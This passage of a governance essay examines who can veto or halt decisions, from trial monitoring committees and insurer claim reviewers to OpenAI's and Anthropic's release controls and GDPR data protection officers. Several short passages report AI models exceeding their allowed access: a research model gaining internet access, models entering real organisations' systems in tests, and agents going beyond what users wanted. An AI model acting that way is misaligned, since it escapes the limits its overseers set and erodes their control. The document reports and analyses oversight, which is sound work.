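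An ethics board makes its main decision before a trial begins, when nobody knows whether the drug will help or harm. Many large trials therefore have a data monitoring committee, a small group of doctors and statisticians from outside the trial who examine the results as they accumulate. In a blinded trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the drug, and normally neither does the sponsor, but the committee can see deaths and side effects separately for each group.

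The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested drugs that doctors were already giving to people who had survived heart attacks. Its sponsor, part of the US National Institutes of Health, stopped two of the drugs in 1989 on the monitoring committee's advice. By then 56 of the 730 patients on those drugs had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on a placebo. The doctors treating these patients could not have seen this difference, because they did not know which patients were taking the drugs.

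A committee that checks a trial's results often will sometimes be misled by chance. If a drug has no effect and the committee checks five times, using the conventional 5% threshold each time, it has about a 14% chance of seeing a "significant" difference at least once. Committees therefore usually agree on stricter thresholds before any results come in. Agreeing in advance also makes a decision to stop the trial easier to defend, since nobody can accuse the members of inventing a standard to fit a result they disliked.

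The committee can recommend that the trial continue, change, pause recruitment or stop, but it usually cannot order any of these. The sponsor decides, and may carry on against the committee's advice, though it then has to explain why it did not follow a written recommendation. The FDA's 2006 guidance advises sponsors to pass a committee's safety recommendations to the agency and to the ethics boards. Whatever the sponsor decides, a board can suspend its approval of the trial, and the FDA can order the trial to stop.

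In March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine was 79% effective in a US trial. The trial's monitoring committee, which had seen more recent results, told the company and US health officials that the figure was outdated and potentially misleading. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases made the disagreement public within a day, and AstraZeneca soon revised the figure to 76%. The dispute was about an announcement, not about whether to stop the trial. The committee had no formal power over the company's press releases, but it got its way because it had better information and could take it to health officials.

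### Who can stop a release at OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the staff committee that reviews severe risks, has less leverage than that. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates) appoints the members for one-year terms and makes every final decision on release. Leadership can reject the group's recommendation or decide without it, because the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Employees can ask for a summary of the recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information, which makes it a little harder to overrule the group quietly.

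OpenAI's board can reverse leadership's decisions. In September 2024, the board's Safety and Security Committee became an independent oversight committee with the authority to delay launches, according to *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board* (Peters, The Verge). The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained stronger terms in October 2025, when OpenAI needed them not to oppose its plan to restructure its for-profit business. Under Delaware's conditions, the committee belongs to the non-profit foundation that controls the company, and it can require extra safeguards or halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

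This is a veto that the company's executives cannot overrule. The foundation's board presumably could, since the committee is part of that board. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is not allowed to sit on the company's board, but nearly all the foundation's other directors did at the time of the restructuring. Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025 whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release.

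However, Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This is good evidence that bad test results can stop a launch at OpenAI. But leadership had the authority to drop the release by itself, so the case is weak evidence that a reviewer could stop a launch against leadership's wishes.

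The Safety Advisory Group also depends on other people for those test results. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Leadership can also change the rules that would require it to stop. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to stop developing any model that reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks until the company had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI began to rewrite the framework in August 2026, after its Astra model came close to that level, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Two weeks later, the company announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the level and needed stronger safeguards before release. OpenAI may not have broken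 the old rule, which let work resume once the safeguards were specified. But the people whom the rule restrained also decided what would satisfy it, and the Safety Advisory Group could only advise on changes to it.

### Stopping a model that is already running

OpenAI stopped work already under way at least three times in 2026. It paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after staff saw failures that its tests had missed, and later restored limited access, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). In August it announced a pause of some training, which Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) compared with the policies of OpenAI's rivals. It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing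 frontier AI risk*.

In November OpenAI described Control Room, a central system for tracking and halting models across its research computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that a model's output stops within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system itself goes down. A job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

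The 35 seconds begin only when someone decides to intervene. A faster switch would not have helped in June 2026, when OpenAI's on-call staff chose not to act on an alert, but an automatic halt might have. In cases that still need a person, it matters whether a junior engineer can order a halt without asking a manager, and who can reverse that order.

A company can also rely less on someone objecting. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). An independent reviewer who had to accept the documents could veto the next stage of training, but the requirement would add little more than paperwork if the training team only had to file them.

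### Anthropic's officer, trust and pause commitments

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together decide whether the company has assessed a model's risks adequately and whether to go ahead. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, they ordinarily make this decision before reporting it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust elects most of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic shares.

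The exception applies when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risks other companies' models already pose. The board and the Trust must then both approve the risk report, so either can veto it. The trigger is well chosen, because a company under competitive pressure will find that argument very easy to believe. The Trust can also demand an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic (2026) added both powers in April. The reviewers can publish criticism but cannot block anything.

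The Responsible Scaling Officer's power is harder to assess. The officer's duties include approving decisions to develop or deploy models, which implies the right to refuse. But the officer makes the final judgement jointly with the chief executive, and the policy has no procedure for a disagreement between them. An officer who refused would be an employee opposing the head of the company.

In February 2026 Anthropic also weakened its promise to pause. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, reports that the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard alone.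 The company argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace of development.

Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good. It may pause in other situations but has not promised to. The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company has basically given up on hard commitments, though he approves of its honesty in admitting this.

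Anthropic's change to its promise moves the burden of proof onto the reviewer who wants to refuse. A reviewer who thought the protections inadequate could point to the old promise, and colleagues who wanted to go ahead had to explain why it did not apply. That reviewer may now have to persuade them that waiting is better than letting a rival take the lead. Anthropic may still be right about the race, and a promise it would have broken under pressure would not have protected anyone.

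There is no public record of the officer or the Trust blocking a release. According to Axios, Anthropic argued in August 2026 that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. This is only partly reassuring, because Anthropic has also disclosed that its models got into real organisations' systems during tests, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports.

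### When reviewers refuse too much

A reviewer's bad refusal stands if nobody can overrule it. Fear of blame also pushes reviewers towards refusal, since people seldom notice when a useful treatment arrives late. Critics of ethics boards have good evidence of the delays. In the Veterans Affairs study, approval took a median of 286 days, and 798 days at the slowest site. Staff spent about 4,680 hours on the process over 19 months. Twelve sites asked for changes that would have directly increased the risk to participants, and two insisted on them.

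People can die when a review delays a treatment. In a 2011 article, Simon Whitney and Carl Schneider, two critics of the system, proposed a way to estimate how many. If a hypothetical new treatment would save 2,000 lives a year, a six-month delay would lead to about 1,000 deaths. The calculation is sound for a treatment that works and that reaches patients six months later because of the review. It would be a mistake to apply it to every study that waits for a board, because many treatments under test turn out not to work.

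Blocked research is harder to count because studies that never take place leave no published results. One well-known case involved a checklist for inserting catheters, which helped intensive care units in Michigan cut bloodstream infections by up to 66%. The ethics board at Johns Hopkins University had judged the project exempt, but in 2007 the federal Office for Human Research Protections decided that it should have had fuller ethical review. Data collection stopped until the agency relented in early 2008. The interruption came from an additional authority with the power to refuse, and every such authority adds its own mistakes.

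This evidence shows that boards can be slow and sometimes foolish, but not that they refuse too much overall, because nobody has measured the harm they prevent. The evidence is a strong reason to design a veto carefully, but a much weaker reason to let managers overrule it.

Deadlines are the most direct remedy for delay. Ethics committees in Britain's National Health Service have long worked to a limit of 60 days, not counting time spent waiting for the applicant's answers. A deadline needs a rule for what happens when it passes. If the action then goes ahead automatically, the veto becomes a power to delay, and a manager can get around it by overloading the reviewer. It would be safer to pass the overdue case to another reviewer and keep the action blocked in the meantime.

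Requiring written reasons helps guard against refusals that come from habit or a grudge. US institutional review boards must already give an investigator written reasons for a refusal and a chance to respond. The investigator can also use the reasons to see what to fix. But if a reviewer has to write a page to refuse and only click a button to approve, the extra work slightly discourages refusals. Asking for a short reason in both cases would avoid this.

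An appeal against a refusal should go to a body as independent as the reviewer, because an appeal to the reviewer's manager would undo the protection. In Britain, researchers can appeal against a refusal and have a different ethics committee consider the study. However, appeals also let more dangerous studies through. Suppose each committee wrongly refuses 10% of good studies and wrongly approves 20% of dangerous ones, independently of the other, and everyone who is refused appeals. Appeals then reduce the share of good studies refused from 10% to 1%, but raise the share of dangerous ones approved from 20% to 36%. If the second committee reads the first one's reasons, and therefore approves only 5% of the dangerous studies it sees, the total falls to 24%. The applicant should not be able to choose the second committee, for the same reasons that a factory should not choose its auditor.

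A slow appeal over the release of an AI model could cost the company a good deal of money, but a second panel should usually be able to read the evidence in a few weeks. Refusing one action by an AI agent normally does much less harm, because the agent can propose another way to do the task or a second person can review it within minutes, so a strict veto is easier to justify. Stopping an agent partway through a task needs more care, since an agent that has moved half of a company's records to a new database may do more damage by halting immediately than by finishing or undoing the move.

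## Workload, targets and the cost of disagreeing with the AI

An employer can get reviewers to agree with the AI almost always without taking away their power to veto its actions. It can give them too little time per case, such as four seconds, set targets they can meet only by agreeing, or require an explanation only when they disagree.

The best-documented cases come from US health insurance, where reviewers are under pressure to deny payment for care. The software typically recommends ending or denying payment, so overriding it costs the insurer money. But software can also recommend paying for care that a patient doesn't need, so independent reviewers must be free to overrule it in either direction.

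### A 1% target at naviHealth

naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, manages nursing-home stays for companies that sell Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US health programme for older and disabled people. Its algorithm, nH Predict, compares each patient with a database of six million earlier ones and predicts how long the patient will need to stay. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT investigated how staff used these predictions, in a 2023 series reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page.

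Case managers ran the algorithm, assembled the medical records and decided whether to press for more days. One of naviHealth's physicians then made the final decision. According to internal documents, the company's 2022 target for case managers was to keep stays within 3% of the days the algorithm predicted, and it narrowed this to less than 1% for 2023. The target applied to all of a case manager's patients combined, so ten patients predicted to stay 100 days in total could stay 101.

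The target left very little room for extra days. One case manager had 27 patients, and 40 in a busy week. If 27 patients each had a predicted stay of 17 days, the total would be 459 days, and the target would allow about four and a half more. A nursing-home association told a Senate inquiry about a patient whose predicted discharge date was about 16 days before a prescribed course of intravenous medicine ended. Keeping that one patient in care until then would use more than three times the allowance for all 27, unless other patients went home early.

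Former employees said they could be disciplined and possibly fired for missing the target, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals that included length of stay. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload, so it is unclear whether she would have been fired for missing the length-of-stay target alone.

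Supervisors also asked staff who departed from the prediction to explain why, and questioned whether those who did so repeatedly needed retraining. When a patient appealed and stayed longer as a result, managers wanted to know what had gone wrong.

All this pressure fell on case managers, who did not make the final decision, so a rule that protected only the physicians who made it would have missed much of the problem. Physicians had the authority to extend a stay, but they relied on case managers to argue for it, and a case manager worried about the target might never ask. Asking did not always help, either. In 2021, staff complained that one physician kept overturning their recommendations for continued care, and a supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing."

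UnitedHealth told Ross and Herman that naviHealth does not use the tool to deny care or give employees incentives to do so. It said medical directors make those decisions using Medicare's criteria. A naviHealth spokesperson said the 1% target was based on company-wide data and was one of several performance measures. The spokesperson also said that supervisors looked into why someone missed the target, and that the company did not apply it to an individual patient's care. But a case manager can change an average only through decisions about individual patients, so the incentive remains even if no supervisor mentions a particular patient.

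The reporters saw the target in internal documents, which is strong evidence for it. The evidence for discipline is weaker because it comes from a few former employees, most of them anonymous.

### What the lawsuit may reveal

Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. The trial judge found that federal law overrode several of their claims but allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. Both depend on UnitedHealth's plan documents, which said that clinical staff and physicians would make claim decisions.

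In its March 2026 *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota required UnitedHealth to hand over records, going back to November 2017, on how naviHealth's care coordinators and medical directors were evaluated, paid and disciplined. The company must also produce its internal AI Review Board's documents on nH Predict and name the board's members. UnitedHealth had argued that the board was irrelevant to a contract dispute. The personnel records could show whether people lost their jobs for missing the target, and whether managers treated staff differently before nH Predict was introduced.

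UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict determined coverage, and no court has decided the question. Magistrate Judge Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the families until 31 December 2026 to ask for the case to proceed as a class action and set December 2027 as the date for the case to be ready for trial. A later *Scheduling Order* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) let UnitedHealth amend its answer to the complaint and required both sides to propose new deadlines, so these dates may be pushed back.

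The 90% error rate that news coverage often gives for nH Predict comes from the complaint and is the share of appealed denials that were reversed (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*). Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all denials could be much lower.

The complaint's other figure, that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, matters more for understanding the reviewers' incentives. If both figures are right, 1,000 denials lead to two appeals and about two reversals. A reviewer could make hundreds of wrong denials and hear about almost none of them, while every extra day in a nursing home counts in the monthly figures. In terms of the earlier refusal rule, a reviewer who wrongly agrees with the algorithm is very unlikely to be caught, but one who disagrees is worse off every time.

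### 1.2 seconds per claim at Cigna

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system called PXDX at Cigna, another large insurer. The system checks whether Cigna accepts the test or procedure on a claim for the patient's diagnosis. If not, it marks the claim for denial and a company doctor signs off. Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said that the doctors approved denials in batches without opening patient files, and one former Cigna doctor said that a batch of 50 took 10 seconds.

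Denying 300,000 claims takes 100 hours of doctors' time at 1.2 seconds each, but would take 25,000 hours at five minutes each. That is roughly 78 doctors working full time for the two months. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, said manual review would be an "administrative hassle" and require many more medical directors. Many of the claims were for only a few hundred dollars, and Cigna had previously found it cheaper to pay some of them than to review them.

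One Cigna doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. If she had spent all 320 working hours on them, she would have had less than ten seconds for each. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many cases they had cleared, but the reporting does not establish that the company punished slow directors. Even without the threat of punishment, a doctor who sees no patient records has no basis for disagreeing.

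Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. It said the system was meant to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that patients had already received the care by the time of the review. The last point is true, but a patient can still get the bill. The Hospitalist reported that two Cigna members later sued in California, arguing that the company had broken a state rule requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review. That case was also still pending in late September 2026, according to Potter.

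PXDX is a matching list, much simpler than a modern AI model. For some claims a second might be enough, for example if the doctor's office entered an obviously wrong code. But a doctor who does not open the file cannot tell those claims from the ones where the list is wrong. One patient had bone pain, and his doctor ordered a vitamin D test, which confirmed a deficiency. Cigna refused to pay because he had no previously documented deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer who read his records found that it had been necessary.

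### Laws that require a clinician's judgement

Many states already required a doctor to review medical denials when Cigna was using PXDX this way. A former Cigna executive told ProPublica that the company's lawyers had approved the idea. A law that requires only a doctor's signature is therefore weak protection, at least if a company interprets it as Cigna apparently did.

Some newer laws specify what the clinician has to do. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, forbids software to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed clinician has to make that decision after considering the patient's own history and circumstances and the treating doctor's recommendation. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires an insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually, exercise independent medical judgement and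 not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. In 2025, Texas barred automated systems from making adverse decisions, even in part.

These laws would make a 1.2-second review very hard to defend, because nobody can consider a medical history in that time. They are less useful against a length-of-stay target. A physician with ten minutes per case can read the file, form a view and still know that the company prefers short stays. The California and Arizona laws set no minimum review time or caseload limit, so a regulator would have to determine from the records whether a clinician had really exercised judgement.

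They also generally do not apply to Medicare Advantage, where naviHealth operates, because federal law overrides most state rules there. Since 2024, federal rules have required these insurers to base their decisions on each patient's circumstances. Medicare's guidance adds that an algorithm's predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending payment. That guidance covers the reason given for a denial, so a company could comply with it and still appraise its staff on how closely they match the prediction.

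### Paying reviewers from averted spending

In January 2026 the traditional, government-run part of Medicare began its own pilot of AI-assisted review, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR. It covers six states and is due to last six years. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for selected treatments, such as skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. The software can help approve a request, but only a licensed clinician can recommend against payment.

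Medicare pays these companies a share of the spending their reviews prevent, adjusted for measures of quality, whereas auditors under Gujarat's reformed pollution audits received a fixed fee. As a made-up example, if a company keeps 10% of what it saves and a doctor requests a $10,000 procedure, the company earns $1,000 if it refuses and the refusal stands, and nothing if it approves. When the software suggests refusal, having a clinician spend another half-hour on the case might cost the company $75 and could lead to an approval, so the company has a financial reason not to provide that time.

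The clinician may be on a salary and receive none of this money. But the company sets the clinician's caseload and pace and judges their performance, which are the same means of influence that naviHealth reportedly used. Medicare officials told KFF Health News in 2025 that a qualified clinician would review every refusal and that companies could not have pay arrangements tied to denial rates. These safeguards are worthwhile because they prevent a bonus for each refusal, but the company's income still depends on successful refusals.

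Medicare had good reasons to want more refusals of some treatments. Its spending on skin substitutes rose from about $250 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024, and much of that growth is hard to explain by patients' needs. Doctors and manufacturers who earn money from each treatment are biased in favor of approval. A reviewer paid a fixed fee by Medicare, with enough time to read the file, could refuse wasteful requests without having a stake in refusing the others. Medicare would owe that fee even when the reviews saved nothing, which is presumably part of the appeal of paying reviewers out of savings.

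### When only disagreement needs a reason

Advisers in Poland's job centres could change the category that the computer gave to an unemployed person, but they did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to official figures obtained by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. The reasons given for making so few changes were lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors, and a belief that the computer's result was objective.

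Advisers may have been right to agree with the algorithm in some of these cases. But it worked from a person's record and their answers to a short set of questions, and it would be surprising if it had chosen the same category as an experienced adviser for more than 99% of people. Advisers also entered the answers, so one who disliked the likely result could have recorded an answer differently beforehand. The official figure would not include this, because it counts only the times advisers openly contradicted the computer, which supervisors could see.

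A rule that requires reasons only for disagreement discourages reviewers even more from openly contradicting the AI. Suppose a reviewer has six hours for 60 cases, or six minutes each. Agreeing takes one click, while disagreeing requires a written explanation that takes ten minutes. If the reviewer disagrees with five cases, the explanations take 50 minutes and leave just over five minutes to examine each case. If the reviewer disagrees with 20, the explanations take 200 minutes and leave less than three minutes per case. A reviewer who finds many errors therefore has to examine every case less carefully or miss the target, even if no manager objects to the overrides.

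The effect of requiring people to explain their disagreements with an AI depends on who reads the explanations. In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consult a risk score when setting bail and made release without cash bail the default for defendants with low or moderate scores. Judges who departed from the default had to give a reason. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that the law changed how judges set bail at first, but the change faded as they returned to their old habits. Kentucky's judges are elected, and no line manager appraises them on whether they agree with the score. The duty to give reasons evidently did not constrain them for long. A job-centre adviser on an ordinary contract is in a much weaker position to disagree, because a manager can appraise them on it.

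Reviewers should still give some reasons, because reasons help others to catch a careless or prejudiced override. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, recommend that people who use AI for high-stakes decisions justify them in their own words. If reviewers must do this when they agree with the AI as well as when they disagree, they can't save effort by agreeing. An organisation with many cases could require a reason for every disagreement and for a random tenth of agreements, and allow time for both.

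### Automation bias or pressure from above

The Polish advisers' belief in the computer's objectivity is an example of automation bias. Unlike organisational pressure, it would persist even if the reviewer had a secure job, no target and an indifferent manager. It therefore needs a different remedy, because protection from dismissal only helps reviewers who notice an error but are afraid to report it.

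Automation bias can be very strong. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. No employer stood to gain from these mistakes. Explanations from the AI do not reliably prevent them, according to the research that Kasneci and Kasneci review.

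Shortage of time makes the two causes harder to separate. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers, which is under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Nobody had threatened their jobs, but a reviewer who has to finish on time will naturally lean on the AI's answer, and in a workplace the employer sets the workload. Agreement that looks like misplaced trust may therefore be a response to the workload.

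In a Joint Research Centre experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) studied how 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy used AI recommendations in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from a generic AI that discriminated, and others from an AI programmed to be fair. Participants followed both equally often, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Decisions made with the fair AI were less biased by gender, although participants' own prejudices still affected those decisions.

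The finding that employees put their company's interests first came from interviews with volunteers after the experiment. The interviews also showed that people needed guidance on when to override the AI. The volunteers had no real manager to please and no job at risk, so their ideas about what an employer wants seem to have come from their ordinary work.

These results do not show how much each cause contributed. A participant who accepted an unfair recommendation may have trusted the AI, failed to notice the unfairness, shared the prejudice or assumed that the company would want that candidate. The interviews are suggestive, but people are not always good at explaining their own decisions, and those who volunteered may have differed from the rest. The Polish figures have the same problem, because nobody measured how many categories were left unchanged out of fear and how many out of trust.

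naviHealth is clearer. Its case managers wrote to each other that patients on intravenous antibiotics were not ready to leave, so they had noticed the errors and the algorithm had not fooled them. The obstacle was what happened to their objections. The physicians above them may have been biased towards the algorithm, overworked or under pressure themselves.

An organisation could separate the causes by giving comparable reviewers the same cases and varying one thing at a time: the time allowed, whether a target applies, and whether they record their own judgement before they see the AI's. If removing the target led to many more overrides, pressure would be the main problem. If overrides rose only when reviewers judged first, automation bias would be the more likely cause. The organisation would also need to know which cases the AI had got wrong, because more overrides are not an improvement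 if the AI was right.

### Approving an AI agent's requests

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of requests for permission to take actions such as running a command or editing a file. Most of these requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate for dangerous ones could be different. Users refused about one request in 14, far more often than the Polish advisers changed a category. One plausible reason is that programmers can refuse their own agent's requests without annoying a supervisor.

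The danger for these users is more likely habit. Someone who has approved 50 harmless requests in a row may barely read the next one. Many stop requiring individual approvals. In Anthropic's data from earlier in 2026, new users let the agent act without them in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Some had evidently moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which may be a better use of their attention.

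An employee who approves agents' actions all day would face both the habit and the pressure. Suppose a company's agents make 5,000 requests a day and one reviewer can manage six hours of concentrated work. The reviewer would have about 4.3 seconds for each request. Spending 30 seconds on each would take almost 42 hours and require seven reviewers.

The company could instead let the agents take low-risk actions automatically and send only 2% of requests to a person. The same reviewer would then have 100 requests a day and more than three and a half minutes for each. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend a version of this, with automatic approval for low-risk actions, human confirmation for medium-risk ones and separate verification for the most dangerous.

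The reviewer can then catch only what the filter passes on. Suppose ten of the 5,000 requests are dangerous. A reviewer who rushes through all 5,000 might catch two. If the filter passes on eight of the ten, a reviewer with more time might catch seven, which is far better, but no person sees the two that the filter missed. A gap like this is realistic, since an automated checker for Claude Code missed 17% when Anthropic tested it on a small set of real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted.

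Whoever sets the filter therefore controls much of the reviewer's authority. A product manager who finds the reviews slow could cut the share of requests sent to a person from 2% to 0.5%, and the reviewer would keep every formal power while seeing a quarter as many requests. A manager could also flood the reviewer with trivial requests. It would be safer if changes to the filter or the number of requests per hour required the agreement of the reviewer or someone outside the product team.

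A dangerous request may take ten minutes to investigate and a harmless one ten seconds, so a target of requests cleared per hour penalises reviewers for doing the most important part of their job. Employers could exclude investigation time from the target. They could also judge reviewers partly on seeded tests, which are known bad cases slipped into their normal work, so that hasty approvals count against them.

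## Protection from instruction, dismissal and retaliation

A reviewer with enough time for each case and no target to meet can still lose their job for refusing. The fullest legal protection against this comes from European data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires public bodies, and companies that monitor people or handle sensitive data on a large scale, to appoint a data protection officer. The officer is often an ordinary employee whose duties include telling the employer when it is breaking the law. More than 700,000 organisations had registered an officer by 2023, according to industry research cited in *Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024) by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR.

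### Three rules for data protection officers

The first sentence of Article 38(3) of the GDPR forbids the employer to instruct the data protection officer on how to carry out the role's tasks. In guidelines from 2017, the EU's data protection authorities explained that a manager may not tell the officer what result to reach, how to investigate a complaint or whether to consult the regulator. The employer can give the officer other work if it does not create a conflict of interest.

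The second sentence bars the employer from dismissing or penalising the officer for performing those tasks. Under the guidelines, a delayed promotion or a withheld benefit counts as a penalty, and a threat can be enough. The rule therefore covers subtle pressure that the US ban on "blatant or egregious" interference with Boeing's delegated staff mostly misses. But it applies only when the officer is punished for performing those tasks. An employer can still dismiss an officer for theft or harassment, so one that resents the officer's advice has a reason to look for some other fault.

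The third sentence requires the officer to report directly to the highest level of management, so that nobody in between can filter out bad news.

Even with these protections, officers can only inform, advise and monitor, and management may go ahead against their advice. Officers have much better job protection than most AI reviewers, but less power than an ethics board.

### Two rulings on dismissal

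Leistritz, a German company, appointed its head of legal affairs as data protection officer in February 2018. In July it gave her notice because it planned to outsource both functions. Under German law, a company that must have an officer can end that person's employment only for "just cause", meaning a reason serious enough to justify dismissal without notice. The lower German courts held that a reorganisation was not such a reason. The Federal Labour Court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, whether a country may protect officers more strongly than the GDPR does.

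In *Leistritz AG v LH* (2022), the CJEU held that a country may protect data protection officers from dismissals unrelated to their tasks, as long as employers can still remove an officer who lacks the necessary professional qualities or does not do the job properly. Article 38(3) of the GDPR itself forbids only dismissals and penalties connected with the officer's tasks, though it protects outside contractors as well as staff. Germany's Federal Labour Court later ruled for the officer in the case.

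Under the German rule, officers do not have to prove why their employer wanted to dismiss them, which is usually the hardest part of a retaliation case. The rule also protects their employment for a year after they leave the role, so a company cannot remove them from the role and dismiss them a month later. Some German legal scholars object that this protection puts economic pressure on companies to keep an officer for a long time.

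The second case concerned a data protection officer at X-FAB Dresden who also chaired the works council, which represents the company's employees. X-FAB removed him as data protection officer in December 2017, at the request of the state data protection authority, and later argued that the two posts were incompatible. In *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023), the CJEU held that national protection against dismissal goes too far if it keeps an officer in post who cannot work independently because of a conflict of interest. According to Hunton's *CJEU Clarifies Rules on Conflict of Interest in Relation to DPO Role*, an officer may not also decide the objectives and methods of data processing, and national courts must assess each case on its facts. In June 2023 the Federal Labour Court decided that X-FAB had been entitled to remove the officer.

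This is a sensible limit, because job security is useful here only if it makes the officer independent. An employer could try to exploit the limit by giving an officer conflicting duties and then citing the conflict as grounds for removal. But the GDPR makes the employer responsible for preventing such conflicts, so a court might well reject those grounds.

The remedy for an unlawful dismissal matters too. In Germany the dismissal is void and the officer keeps the job. In Belgium, an officer argued that his employer had dismissed him because of his role, while the employer blamed professional shortcomings. He obtained a protection indemnity of three months' salary, according to Chambers' *Three months' protection indemnity for a dismissed DPO*. If an officer earning €8,000 a month were holding up a product that would bring in €100,000 a day (both figures are invented), the indemnity would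 be €24,000, which the employer would recover in less than six hours of sales.

### How officers fare in practice

In 2023, 25 data protection authorities investigated the position of data protection officers, most of them using a shared questionnaire. They contacted 61,962 organisations and officers and received 17,490 replies, 15,108 from organisations and 2,382 from officers. The European Data Protection Board warns that organisations may have described the officers' position more favourably than the officers would have.

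Even so, in the median country 13.8% of respondents said their officer received instructions on how to do the job, which the first sentence of Article 38(3) forbids. In eight countries the figure was above 20%. On average, 17% said they did not expect the officer to report to top management, and the most common answer was one or two reports a year. About a fifth said their officer also had a role in decisions on data processing, which could easily be the kind of conflict the judges described in X-FAB Dresden. In the median country, only 47% of officers with a budget managed it themselves. One authority thought officers without control of their budget might hesitate to criticise their employer for fear of cuts.

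Dismissals and penalties were much rarer, affecting between 0% and 4.35% of respondents depending on the country. The law may deter retaliation, but it is also possible that many officers never give their employer a reason to retaliate, or that the survey missed those who had already lost their jobs. Employers that can instruct their officers also have less need to dismiss them.

The EDPB's *Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024) reports that most data protection officers said they received no instructions and that management followed their opinions quite well. The authorities found the overall results encouraging. The survey is fairly good evidence that hundreds of thousands of organisations can operate with a protected internal critic. It does not show that the protection makes officers more candid, because nobody compared them with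 similar employees who lacked it.

Breaking the rules on data protection officers can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. However, the authorities in some countries cannot fine public bodies, and officers in the public sector were less likely to have enough resources. The EDPB recommends that officers be able to collect evidence of interference. Otherwise, an officer who loses access to company email on the day of dismissal may have no evidence to show a court.

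### The inspectors general removed in January 2025

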